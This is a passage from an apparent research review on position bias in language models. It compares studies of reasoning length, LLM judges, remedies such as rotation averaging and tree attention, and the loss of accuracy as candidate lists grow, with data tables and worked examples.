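| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
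| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Outside English, only DeepSeek-V4's gap stays close to the 2 points or so that chance would produce in samples of this size. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, so a strong model can reason step by step and still have a large position bias. There are no direct-answer results for the four other languages, so the table shows how much bias remains after reasoning, but not how much reasoning removed.

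### Thinking models and passages

Li and colleagues call thinking models, which are trained to reason at length, nearly immune to position bias. Their evidence comes from two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. On exam questions, turning on thinking made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across the four positions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even without thinking. Turning on thinking lowered that model's accuracy, and Li and colleagues suspect the cause is overthinking on easy questions.

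The passage test used 500 questions in each of English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, with one gold passage among 20. Both models' accuracy varied less with the gold passage's position when thinking was on, but there was little bias to remove. Without thinking, the gaps averaged 3.1 points in English across all eight models and 4.0 to 4.6 points in the other languages, and chance alone could produce gaps of 2 to 4 points. DeepSeek-V4's largest gap was 6.2 points, in Arabic.

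These gaps are small partly because all 19 distractors were drawn at random from the same collection, so most had nothing to do with the question. Hutter and colleagues found much larger gaps when a search program picked the distractors for relevance, as it would in a working system. The list also always had 20 passages, while other researchers have tried chain of thought with up to 160 candidates. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, whose tests include DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, reports much lower accuracy in the middle of long prompts than at the end when the task itself requires reasoning.

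To find out why thinking helped, Li and colleagues gave each question a score from 0 to 5 for the number of gold positions at which DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly. Thinking raised the score on 65 questions. They sorted these by the mistake the model had made without thinking:

- In 38.4% of cases, it had failed to compare or reconcile passages that conflicted.
- In 27.7%, it had cited some passages but missed the most relevant one.
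- In 33.9%, they found no clear reason.

This is a plausible account of how reasoning helps, since comparing passages takes several steps and a direct answer doesn't allow for them. But it explains less about position bias, because a question that goes from wrong at all five positions to right at all five counts as a gain of 5, even though the answer never depended on the order. The analysis also leaves out the questions on which thinking made the results worse.

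Tests of models as judges also tend to favour reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), turning on thinking raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same under various manipulations, including swapping the two answers, from 83–91% to 91–94%, excluding one manipulation that padded an answer with extra words. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family that answers without long reasoning. The models had to pick the better of two responses in four collections of human preferences. On average, DeepSeek-V3 was 34.5 points more accurate when the better response came second, compared with 11 points for DeepSeek-R1.

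Wang, Lou and colleagues emphasize that thinking models prefer later answers. DeepSeek-R1 did, but its non-thinking relative preferred them much more strongly. The other pair of models they compared fits the claim better. On one dataset, Llama 3.3 was 25 points more accurate when the better response came first, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 11 points more accurate when the better response came second. Inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two responses also made models choose the later one more often, so some of the preference may come from a habit of treating whatever follows a pause as the corrected answer.

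### Longer reasoning and more bias

Wang compares questions within each model rather than comparing models with and without thinking. Across thirteen configurations, Wang finds that the questions that draw the longest reasoning are also those on which position matters most. The full DeepSeek-R1 nonetheless has a small overall bias, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results for large thinking models.

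The obvious alternative explanation is question difficulty. Models reason longer on hard questions and are also less certain of their answers, so a small position bias can change which option they choose. A simplified example with two options shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model's odds of choosing the correct option are 19 to 1 on an easy question and 1.5 to 1 on a hard one, and that position multiplies the odds of whichever option comes first by the same factor on both questions.

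| Question and position factor | Correct option first | Correct option second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, factor of 2 | 97% | 90% | 7 points |
| Hard, factor of 2 | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| Easy, factor of 1.5 | 97% | 93% | 4 points |
| Hard, factor of 1.5 | 69% | 50% | 19 points |

With a factor of 2, the hard question has more than four times the gap of the easy one. If the model also thinks longer about the hard question, bias rises with length even though length has no effect on it. If extra thinking on every question then lowers the factor to 1.5, both gaps shrink, but the hard question, which has the longer reasoning, still has a much larger gap. So within a model, longer reasoning can be associated with more bias even if extra thinking reduces the bias on every question.

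DeepSeek-R1 seems to write its longest reasoning when it is struggling. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted the model's answers to competition maths problems into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short answers and fell to 44.4% among the longest. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. Adjusting for accuracy only partly separates the effect of length from that of difficulty, because a few right and wrong answers only roughly measure how evenly the model was split between options. A better test would use a model such as Qwen3-30B-Thinking, whose accuracy hardly varied with length in the same study, because any link between length and bias would be harder to attribute to difficulty.

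Position bias may also make the reasoning longer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model forms a guess as soon as it encounters a question, and reflects for much longer when its reasoning contradicts that guess. If position influences the guess, the model will think longest on the questions where position led it to guess wrong.

*Value Leakage* (2026) shows that such correlations can mislead. It studied a different bias, the pull of a model's values on its numerical estimates, and found that longer reasoning was associated with less bias, including on 8 of 9 questions for Claude Opus 4.7. But the models reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavored, so according to the paper, the correlation doesn't establish that the extra reasoning reduced the bias.

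Wang's strongest evidence comes from interrupting a model's reasoning and resuming it from progressively later points, which intervenes on the reasoning instead of just observing its length. Question difficulty can still confound the results, because only long chains of thought have late points, and most long chains come from hard questions. The cleanest comparison is between early and late points in the same chain, but it doesn't fully separate the amount of reasoning from its content, because a model resumed from a late point also keeps any mistakes it has already made.

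### Questions without a right answer

More reasoning can uncover evidence for one option on an exam question, but a question of preference may have no such evidence, and the model can stay nearly indifferent however long it thinks. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investments described by expected return and risk. In one example, the first investment has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the second has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Either choice is reasonable, depending on the investor's taste for risk.

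In Buchanan and Foster's main experiments, the models could answer only with a single letter. They almost always rejected an investment that was worse on both criteria, and they ranked investments consistently. But moving an option within the list could change how strongly a model preferred it. This changed the model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent, as the two-option example would predict. In further tests of open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, chain of thought could increase the position bias or reverse its direction.

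Small size alone probably doesn't explain this result, because the same kind of prompt cut the gap of the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 15.3 to 5.1 points on exam questions. The kind of question seems to matter more, although no study has tested the same small models on both kinds.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) also found that raising reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks, didn't reduce position bias on questions without a right answer. It tested one model on 18 dilemmas, asking each one 40 times at every effort level. This is a weak test of thinking, however, because the model produced visible reasoning in at most 21.8% of its answers. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), OpenAI's open gpt-oss models graded texts by choosing from a list of scores. Their position bias did not fall steadily as reasoning effort rose.

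### Strong models judging research

Even when a question has a right answer, a model's choice isn't guaranteed to stay the same when the order changes, either. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) copied experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and added one deliberate flaw to each copy. A typical design had about 1,050 words, and the flaw changed only 2% of them. Models had to choose the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs, once with the original first and once with it second.

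The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were right in both orders on 78 to 79% of pairs, while their average accuracy was 86 to 88%. A pair that a model gets right in only one order counts as a flip. Based on the published counts, the flip rate was 14% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 24% for DeepSeek-V4 and 28% for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on 47% of pairs, even at its highest reasoning setting.

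DeepSeek-V4 had one of the smallest gaps in Li and colleagues' exam tests. A model can have a small gap and still flip often, but Ebadian and colleagues' pairs are also much harder. They removed pairs that a group of models had already solved in both orders, which left the pairs most likely to cause flips. Human reviewers judged that only about 86% of the pairs had a real and consequential flaw, and only 66% of the reviewed pairs that none of the three strongest models in the check had solved in both orders. On pairs without such a flaw, the models may have had no clear reason to prefer either design.

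Some flips must also be noise, because each model answered only once per order. But noise would not favour either order, and the models were right more often when the original came first. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how a model judges the sound one.

When a model was right in only one order, its correct answer was rarely a lucky guess. Another model checked the reasoning behind the correct answer in 8,781 such cases and found that it identified the planted flaw and why it mattered in 85.5% of them. For Opus 4.6, the figure was 92%. The models often noticed the same issue in the other order but explained it away. In one example, a model called the exclusion of failed runs a red flag in one order and praised it in the other. Longer reasoning can help a model find a flaw, but it also gives the model room to argue for the design it already favours.

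Order also affected the length of the reasoning. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models wrote more when the original came second. The two prompts contained the same designs, so the difficulty of the designs can't explain the difference in length. This supports the idea that position can partly cause long reasoning.

More reasoning still helped on balance. Ebadian and colleagues varied the effort setting on 1,000 pairs of designs, and every model chose correctly in both orders more often as it used more tokens, though with diminishing returns. The choice of model mattered more, since Opus 5 at its lowest effort matched or beat most other models at their highest. Scoring each design separately removes the order altogether, but it lowered accuracy by 4 to 19 points.

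### Where the findings agree, and what would settle the rest

Most of these results are compatible. Li and colleagues average over all questions, while Wang separates them by reasoning length. If three quarters of a model's answers had a gap of 1 point and the quarter with the longest reasoning had a gap of 10, all favouring the same position, the overall gap would be just over 3 points. A developer who looked only at the overall gap would think the model was nearly unbiased and miss the serious problem in the answers with the longest reasoning.

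Similarly, reasoning helps more on some kinds of question than others because it reduces position bias when it produces a clear case for one option, as it usually does when a capable model answers exam questions. When the options are nearly equal or the model can't tell which consideration should decide, position still influences the answer. This happens both with investment choices that have no right answer and with research designs that have one. This is also why larger models look more stable on exams, which are easier for them, but still change their answers on harder material when the options are reordered.

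The results don't settle whether extra thinking adds bias on a given question. Wang's answer is yes, and the rising accuracy in both orders in *Tampered ML* suggests that any such effect is usually smaller than the benefit. An experiment could decide this by varying the length of reasoning on the same questions:

1. Choose questions with a right answer at several levels of difficulty, and add some that are matters of preference.
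2. Ask each one in every order, or in every rotation for longer lists, and stop the reasoning at randomly assigned lengths such as 0, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. Models that finish early would need a prompt to continue.
3. Repeat each prompt several times, to measure how often the answer changes without any change of order.
4. Compare each question with itself at different lengths, using the flip rate between orders minus the flip rate between repeats.

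If longer reasoning itself adds bias, this difference should grow as the model uses more tokens on the same question. If question difficulty explains Wang's link between length and bias, the difference should stay level or shrink, even though the model would still be most biased on questions that naturally draw long reasoning.

A test of whether longer reasoning reduces position bias would have to control the actual length of the reasoning, not just the length requested. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, studied other biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, and asked models for up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of thinking. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 tokens at all three settings, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 1,600, often exceeding the lowest limit. Within the lengths the models actually produced, Kraishan found no reliable drop in bias with more thinking.

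Ebadian and colleagues tested the same pairs in both orders at several levels of reasoning effort, but they report only how often the models were right in both orders. That figure can rise just because the models become more accurate. Counting the pairs judged correctly in only one order, at each level of effort, would show whether the models change their verdicts less often when the order is swapped.

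## Is the bias one fixed preference or different for each question?

A model might favour the first option on every question, or it might favour the first on some questions and the last on others. Several remedies apply the same correction to every question, which can't remove a preference that changes from one question to the next. PriDe, for example, divides one average preference out of the model's answers, and rules for ordering passages rely on the favoured places staying the same.

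Suppose a model slightly prefers the right option on each of two questions, with odds of 1.5 to 1. Being listed first multiplies an option's odds by 4 on the first question, and being listed last has the same effect on the second. The model then gets the first question right only when the right option comes first, and the second only when it comes last. Its accuracy is 50% whether the right option comes first or last, so the position gap is zero and PriDe has no average preference to correct. Yet swapping the options changes both answers. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the log-odds recovers the original odds of 1.5 to 1 in both cases.

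In longer lists, an option's chance of being chosen may also depend on which options come before it, and averaging over rotations can't fully remove this effect.

| Source of the order effect | One correction for all questions | Averaging each question's rotations | Hiding the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same preference for a place on every question | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| A preference for a place that differs by question | Leaves it | Removes it | Removes it |
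| An effect of the neighbouring options | Leaves it | Removes part of it | Removes it |

Comparing remedies on the same model can therefore indicate where its bias comes from.

### Eight remedies on one model

Liu, Go and colleagues made this comparison in their study of decision models. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 891,107 examples and adapted eight remedies to it. They used seven datasets: three of exam questions with 4 or up to 10 options, three of user requests to sort into 60, 77 or 151 categories, and one of web tasks in which the model chooses the next page element from 10.

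The table gives percentages averaged over the datasets and three training runs. The drop is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the number of tokens the model processes per question, relative to the plain model.

| Method | Average accuracy | Drop | Flip rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 67.9 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 1 |
| PriDe, 5% sample | 67.9 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 1, plus the sample |
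| A separate temperature for each position | 68.0 | 10.4 | 12.6 | 1 |
| Shuffled training, 2 passes through the data | 68.6 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 1 |
| Shuffled training, 4 passes | 67.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 1 |
| Average of 2 random orders | 68.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 2 |
| Average of 4 random orders | 68.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Average of 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 8 |
| Shortlist, then rotate (Runoff) | 68.5 | 0 | 0 | 14 to 32 |
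| Separate encoding | 60.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree attention without retraining | 66.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree attention with training | 67.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eighth remedy, averaging over all rotations, is missing because it took too much computation on the two datasets with the longest lists.

Tree attention, which hides the options from one another, is the best of these methods when the developer can train the model. It removes the drop and matches the plain model's average accuracy, though averaging over eight orders scores 0.8 points higher. Adding the mask to the finished model lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points. Separate encoding also hides the order, but it processes each option without the question, which lowers accuracy by 7.4 points. It does especially badly on questions that ask which option is *not* true, scoring 44.4% against the plain model's 68.0%. This is probably because it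 matches options to the question's topic without accounting for the "not".

Training on shuffled orders makes the model less sensitive to order, but the extra passes through the data make it more sensitive, so the table shows almost no benefit from shuffling. A control model that went through the data four times in one fixed order had a drop of 14.2 points, compared with 9.5 for the model that saw new orders on each pass.

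### What PriDe's failure implies

PriDe and the temperature method both learn one adjustment per position and apply it to every question, which should remove a preference shared by all questions. Neither reduced the drop, so Liu and colleagues infer that most of the model's sensitivity is specific to the question.

Too little data could explain why PriDe made the drop larger on some datasets, but PriDe didn't help where it had more data either. Five percent of the smallest datasets is only 10 questions, from which PriDe had to estimate preferences for 60 or 151 positions. The three datasets with the longest lists account for nearly all of the increase, with their average drop rising from 9.9 to 14.5 points. On the other four, PriDe had between 58 and 106 questions and at most ten positions to estimate, and the drop was 10.9 points without PriDe and 11.0 with it.

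The temperature method is weaker evidence because it could fail even when the model has a fixed preference. It multiplies the logarithm of each position's probability by a constant, whereas a fixed preference adds a constant to it.

A more serious objection is that Liu and colleagues shuffled the options of every training example once, so that the right answer was equally likely to appear in any position. Training therefore did not reward a preference for any position. Most released models probably had less balanced training, and Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found large preferences shared across questions in such models. The inference is convincing for this model but may not hold for others.

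Averaging over every rotation of the options should cancel a preference for certain positions better than averaging over a few random orders. But with 60 options, averaging over all 60 rotations left a drop of 3.9 points, while eight random orders left 2.8. On the exam questions with up to ten options, the figures were 8.7 and 7.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that rotation preserves some bias because it preserves the options' relative order. If they are right, much of the remaining bias comes from neighbouring options. But some may still be a preference for positions, because they averaged probabilities instead of log probabilities, which doesn't cancel such a preference exactly.

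### Evidence from other models

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, averaged logarithms and used eleven general-purpose models without retraining them. On two tasks with 20 options, they measured how often reversing the list changed the answer. If an option's score were its quality plus a preference for its position, averaging over the 20 rotations would reduce that rate to zero, whether or not the preference differed by question.

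| | Bank customers' requests | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by reversal, one order | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| Answers changed by reversal, all rotations | 13.8% | 18.3% |
| Accuracy, one order | 66.5% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy, all rotations | 73.7% | 66.8% |

Rotation removed 58% of the changes on the first task and 45% on the second. Position preferences therefore matter a good deal in these models, but much of the order effect depends on something else. The test can't show whether the preferences were the same on every question, because rotation cancels them either way.

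The models also differ widely in how much the order of the list affects their answers. SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, changed 87% of its answers to the bank requests when the list was reversed. With rotation, it changed only 26%, and its accuracy rose from 41% to 67%. Qwen3-30B-A3B changed 14% without rotation and 10% with it. SmolLM2-1.7B therefore has much more bias that a correction for favoured places could remove.

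The strongest evidence for a measurable preference comes from models that rank search results. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, run the model a second time with the query unchanged and a placeholder in place of every passage. Any preference among the identical placeholders must come from their positions or numbers. With *n* passages left to rank, the corrected score of passage *i* is

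score(*i*) = P(*i* | real passages) − α · (P(*i* | placeholders) − 1/*n*)

where α grows with the model's uncertainty. Suppose four passages remain and α is 1. The model gives the first a probability of 40% and the third 35%, but with placeholders it gives them 45% and 15%. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.45, so the third passage now wins.

On five web-search datasets, this correction raised the average ranking score of Qwen3-0.6B from 49.9 to 54.9 out of 100. Averaging over ten shuffles, which takes far more computation, gave 53.8. That comparison slightly favours the correction, because it started from the search program's order, which is itself informative. Starting from a random order, the correction raised the score from 46.0 to 53.1, so one measurement of the preference worked almost as well as ten shuffles. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction added only 0.2 points on the same datasets,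 but 2.1 on five specialised ones.

These results conflict less with Liu and colleagues' than they seem to. Lv, Gu and colleagues measure the preference again for every query, so they show that much of it doesn't depend on the passages, but not that one measurement would work for all queries. They also report the quality of the rankings, not how well rankings from different orders agree. Subtracting a preference can help a lot and still leave a large order effect. In *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026), which ranks documents by the attention they receive, subtracting the part of attention unrelated to relevance doubled the agreement between rankings made from different orders. But agreement was at most 0.285 before the correction, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, so the corrected rankings still depended heavily on order.

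Fixed preferences seem to be strongest in small general-purpose models and weakest in a model whose training spread the answers evenly across positions. Shuffled training may not remove them from a very small model, though. Lv, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on shuffled lists, and their correction still raised its score on one dataset from 61.2 to 65.5.

Corrections that use a model's average output can also remove real information. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested one on 46,320 decisions. They had already averaged over rotations, so the remaining preference was for particular answers rather than positions. The correction reduced accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% for one model and from 67.6% to 65.6% for another. If "no" is usually the right answer, a model that often answers "no" may be right, but the correction still penalises it. PriDe avoids this problem when measuring position bias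 because it asks each sampled question in every rotation.

### What each remedy costs in time

A method that corrects bias specific to each question has to run on every question, so its running time matters more than that of a correction measured once. Liu and colleagues timed their methods on one GPU, and the table gives the median time per question in milliseconds.

| Method | Exam questions, up to 10 options | Requests, 151 options | Questions about long texts |
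|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 36 | 41 | 413 |
| Average of 8 random orders | 81 | 268 | 3,335 |
| Average of all rotations | 90 | 4,785 | 1,691 |
| Shortlist, then rotate | 138 | 2,768 | 4,172 |
| Separate encoding | 39 | 170 | 2,783 |
| Tree attention | 39 | 44 | 598 |

Tree attention is the only order-invariant method that stays close to the plain model's speed on all three kinds of question. It is 45% slower on long texts when questions arrive one at a time, but it answers as many questions per second as the plain model when they arrive in batches. Each training step takes about 1.2 times as long. Shortlisting is slow because the model must evaluate every option separately before the rotations can start.

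Adding tree attention to a finished model may reduce accuracy more when the model is general-purpose. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried the same kind of mask on Qwen2.5-7B without retraining. On a question with 18 options, accuracy fell to 4.2%, compared with 63.3% for rotation averaging and 5.6% for guessing. They conclude that the model relies on comparing the options as it reads them. Liu and colleagues' model had already learned to score each option from its own final token, which probably made it easier to separate the options.

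### More options or more chances to fail

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of options while keeping the same 200 requests. Each longer list contained all the options from the shorter ones. The table gives the drop in points.

| Method | 4 options | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Shuffled training, 2 passes | 0.6 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
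| Shuffled training, 4 passes | 0.9 | 2.5 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 15.1 |
| Average of 2 random orders | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Average of 8 random orders | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Average of all rotations | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

They conclude that order sensitivity grows with the number of options and that averaging can't reliably offset the increase. But they tested each question in as many orders as it had options, so longer lists gave the model more chances to fail. If each order independently caused a failure 2% of the time, 98% of questions would have no failures in one order, 92% would have none in 4 orders, and only 30% would have none in 60. The drop from one order to all of them would grow from 6 points with 4 options to 68 points with 60, even though the model was equally reliable on both lists.

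The table alone can't show that longer lists made the plain model less reliable, because the extra orders could account for all the growth in its drop. An added order can increase the drop only through questions the model answered correctly in every earlier order, so on average each one adds no more than the one before. The first order adds nothing, since accuracy on a single order is just average accuracy. Going from 4 orders to 60 can therefore multiply the drop by at most 59/3, or almost 20. For the plain model, that would turn 0.8 points into as many as 15.7, which is more than the 11.0 observed.

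They probably did, however, because real failures tend to fall on the same questions. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues tested Kev, an open family of decision models, on more orders while keeping the number of options fixed. With four options, using all 24 orders instead of 4 lowered worst-case accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points. With ten options, using 50 random orders instead of 10 lowered it by 2 to 4 points. The 4-billion-parameter Kev already had a drop of about 11 points on one of these exams, so six times as many orders increased the drop by only about half. If the plain model's failures cluster in the same way, extra orders explain only a small part of the growth in its drop.

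Some released systems became much less stable as the list of options grew, with drops that increased by more than extra orders can explain. On the dataset with 151 categories, the drop for OpenAI's Decisions API rose from 4.0 points with 20 options to 19.1 with 50, but extra orders could have raised it to at most 10.3. On the other dataset, the drop for Intern-Decision, an open model with 4 billion parameters, rose from 26.4 points with 40 options to 68.2 with 60, but extra orders could have raised it to at most 39.9.

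Flip rates avoid the problem because they compare pairs of orders and don't rise just because there are more pairs. Across the datasets, they don't rise steadily with list length. The plain model's flip rate was 6.4% and 14.6% on the two exams with four options, 32.2% on the exam with up to ten, and 4.3% on requests with 151 categories. Difficulty seems to matter more than length here, since the model averaged 38.7% accuracy on the exam with up to ten options and 89.6% on the requests. A fair test would compare flip rates for the same questions at each list length, but Liu and colleagues don't report those rates.

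Even a fairly low rate of order effects becomes a serious problem when software acts on one decision after another, because failures can accumulate. Mammoth, a 27-billion-parameter model, was the most stable of the ten models tested. On web tasks under the worst order, it kept 88.8% of its average success after one step and 53.8% after five. Five independent steps at 88.8% would leave 55%, so the model needn't have become less stable along the way.

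### The General Motors benchmark

The controlled comparison covers only short options, but Gupte, Dixit and colleagues (2025) tested three remedies on passages in *What Works for 'Lost-in-the-Middle' in LLMs?*, a study at General Motors. They used descriptions of 92 control variables from the company's vehicle software, writing the same facts both as a structured list of fields and as ordinary prose. Each prompt held 22 or 25 short documents, about 4,000 tokens in all, and the model had to find a detail about one variable and name the document that contained it.

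The remedies were Ms-PoE, which shrinks the distances between tokens; channel scaling, which weakens one internal signal for position; and fine-tuning based on information-intensive training, which places the needed fact throughout the prompt. The fine-tuning data had 60,000 examples with the fact in evenly spread positions and another 60,000 with it in the middle. The models tested were Llama-2-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, and Vicuna-7B, a version of it trained on conversations. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

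| Model and method | Naming the document, list | Naming the document, prose | Finding the detail, list | Finding the detail, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unmodified | 24 | 28 | 64 | 79 |
| with Ms-PoE | 21 | 31 | 55 | 74 |
| with channel scaling | 14 | 23 | 54 | 71 |
| with fine-tuning | 2 | 12 | 47 | 54 |
| Vicuna-7B, unmodified | 35 | 63 | 53 | 72 |
| with Ms-PoE | 46 | 61 | 60 | 77 |
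| with channel scaling | 47 | 59 | 65 | 71 |
| with fine-tuning | 43 | 70 | 59 | 87 |

The remedies improved Vicuna's average in 9 of 12 comparisons and Llama's in only 1 of 12, although the two models have the same architecture. Their effect also depended on format. Ms-PoE and channel scaling raised Vicuna's accuracy at naming the document by 11 and 12 points when the facts were in lists, but lowered it by 2 and 4 points when the facts were in prose.

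Accuracy shifted more at individual positions than the averages show. With prose, Ms-PoE raised Vicuna's accuracy at naming the tenth document from 39% to 67% but lowered it for the sixteenth from 75% to 53%. Channel scaling lowered the tenth from 39% to 20% and raised the sixteenth from 75% to 80%. Fine-tuning raised the tenth to 86% but lowered the seventh from 42% to 26%. If Vicuna had one fixed bias, a correction that worked on lists should also have worked on the same facts in prose. The weak positions evidently depend on the format as well as the model, which agrees with Yi and colleagues' finding that removing punctuation and labels changed where attention went.

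Gupte and colleagues also tested FILM-7B, a model that had already gone through full information-intensive training. It averaged 83 to 88% on the four tasks. The training may not explain these scores, because FILM-7B also accepts prompts of 32,000 tokens, while the test prompts nearly filled the 4,096-token limit of the other two models. Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts 128,000 tokens and didn't have this particular training, did better than FILM-7B on three of the four tasks. When the prompts grew to 12,000 tokens, FILM-7B's accuracy at naming the document from lists fell from 83% to 52%. Its accuracy was 100% when the document came first and 37% when it was 75th, so the training had not eliminated its position bias.

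The benchmark has only ten questions. The researchers ran each one 50 times at every position they tested, which reduces random variation in the answers but doesn't make the questions more varied. A different result on one question could move an average by up to 10 points, about as much as most of the gains in the table. The losses for fine-tuned Llama are too large to explain this way, but most of the smaller differences could be explained by a single question.

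Neither study compares remedies on a large thinking model or uses many long passages. Liu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model can't reason before it answers, and the General Motors prompts stop at about 12,000 tokens. For a thinking model reading a hundred full documents, a developer could test for a fixed preference by measuring accuracy at each position on half of the questions and checking whether the same positions do best on the other half. If they do, the preference is worth correcting once for all questions. If they don't, but the flip rate is high, the developer needs a remedy that works on each question separately.

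## What happens as passages and options multiply

A list of 100 passages gives the model more items to compare than a list of ten, makes the text longer, and fills more of the context window, which is the longest prompt the model accepts. All three usually grow together, so an experiment that only adds items can't show which of them caused the harm. But they can vary separately, as in these four lists from the experiments below.

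| List | Items | Tokens | Share of an 8,192-token window | Share of a 128,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short category names | 160 | 1,400 | 17% | 1% |
| Retrieved passages | 40 | 8,000 | Nearly all | 6% |
| Candidate passages | 160 | 14,400 | Too long | 11% |
| Candidate diagnoses | 160 | 18,600 | Too long | 15% |

Accuracy can also fall without a rise in position bias. Suppose a model's answers don't depend on the order of the options, and each distractor has an independent 0.3% chance of beating the gold option. The model would be right 98.8% of the time with 5 options (0.997⁴), but only 62% of the time with 160 (0.997¹⁵⁹). Its flip rate would be zero in both cases, so no remedy for position bias would improve its accuracy.

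### From 5 to 640 candidates

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 candidate answers, exactly one of them correct. In one task, based on HotpotQA questions, models had to pick the relevant passage. In another, they had to pick a diagnosis using hospital records. The researchers used 200 questions per task, then repeated the passage task with 1,000. The table gives percent accuracy.

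| Model and task | 5 candidates | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, passages | 99.3 | 91.2 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passages | 95.3 | 62.2 | – | – |
| Phi-4-mini, passages | 88.0 | 28.7 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4, diagnoses | 98.5 | 77.5 | 68.0 | 49.0 |

The open models did far worse on diagnoses. With 640 candidates, Qwen3-30B scored about 9%, Llama about 2% and Phi-4-mini about 0%. These candidates take up roughly 75,000 tokens, more than half of Llama's context window, so the input's length and the share of the window it fills may add to the difficulty.

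Llama scores 62.2% with 160 passages, almost exactly the same as the imaginary model that has no information about the order. The size of the fall is therefore little evidence of its cause, and Lin and colleagues ran several controls to narrow the cause down.

One experiment tested the effect of length by keeping the candidates the same and adding up to 7,520 tokens of filler. This did little harm on the passage task, where accuracy, averaged over the amounts of filler, changed by −0.4 points for Qwen3-30B, +1.1 for Llama and +6.4 for Phi-4-mini. On diagnoses, the three models lost 2.5 to 6.5 points, still much less than they lost when candidates were added. However, the filler was an easy kind of extra text, a short repeated paragraph stating that it was unrelated to the question. It was also only about half as long as a list of 160 passages.

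Two other results are more persuasive. Lengthening the distractors increased prompts with 160 diagnoses from about 13,000 to 20,000 tokens, but it didn't consistently lower accuracy the way adding candidates did. Adding candidates also lowered accuracy on a task with short category names, where 160 candidates take up only about 1,400 tokens.

### Why the correct answer loses

Lin and colleagues compared the log-probabilities a model assigned to the correct answer and to the strongest distractor. The difference shrank as the list grew, and sometimes became negative. The correct answer's log-probability fell sharply while the strongest distractor's stayed fairly level, so they conclude that the model loses confidence in the correct answer and that stronger distractors are not the main problem.

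We can't separate these two explanations using the scores, because probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose each option's probability is its share of the total weight. If the correct answer has a weight of 20 and four distractors have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the correct answer gets 80% and the strongest distractor gets 8%. If more distractors bring the total weight to 125, and the strongest of them has a weight of 10, the correct answer drops to 16% and the strongest distractor still gets 8%, even though the correct answer's own weight hasn't changed.

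There is better evidence that position bias grows as options multiply. When choosing among 160 candidate diagnoses, the three open models made 46 to 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list, which held only about 20% of the correct answers. They still favored the first fifth when the candidates were numbered from highest to lowest, so the bias comes from position and not from small numbers.

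Lin and colleagues also held the distractors fixed and moved only the correct answer. The later it came, the less often Llama chose it, and this effect grew with longer lists. In a related test with 80 passages, they found which distractor the model chose when the correct answer was missing, then inserted the correct answer at different places. The model chose the same distractor more often when the correct answer came late. Some stronger models recovered slightly when the correct answer was at the very end of the list. There are no position results for GPT-5.4, so its fall to 49% may have little to do with order.

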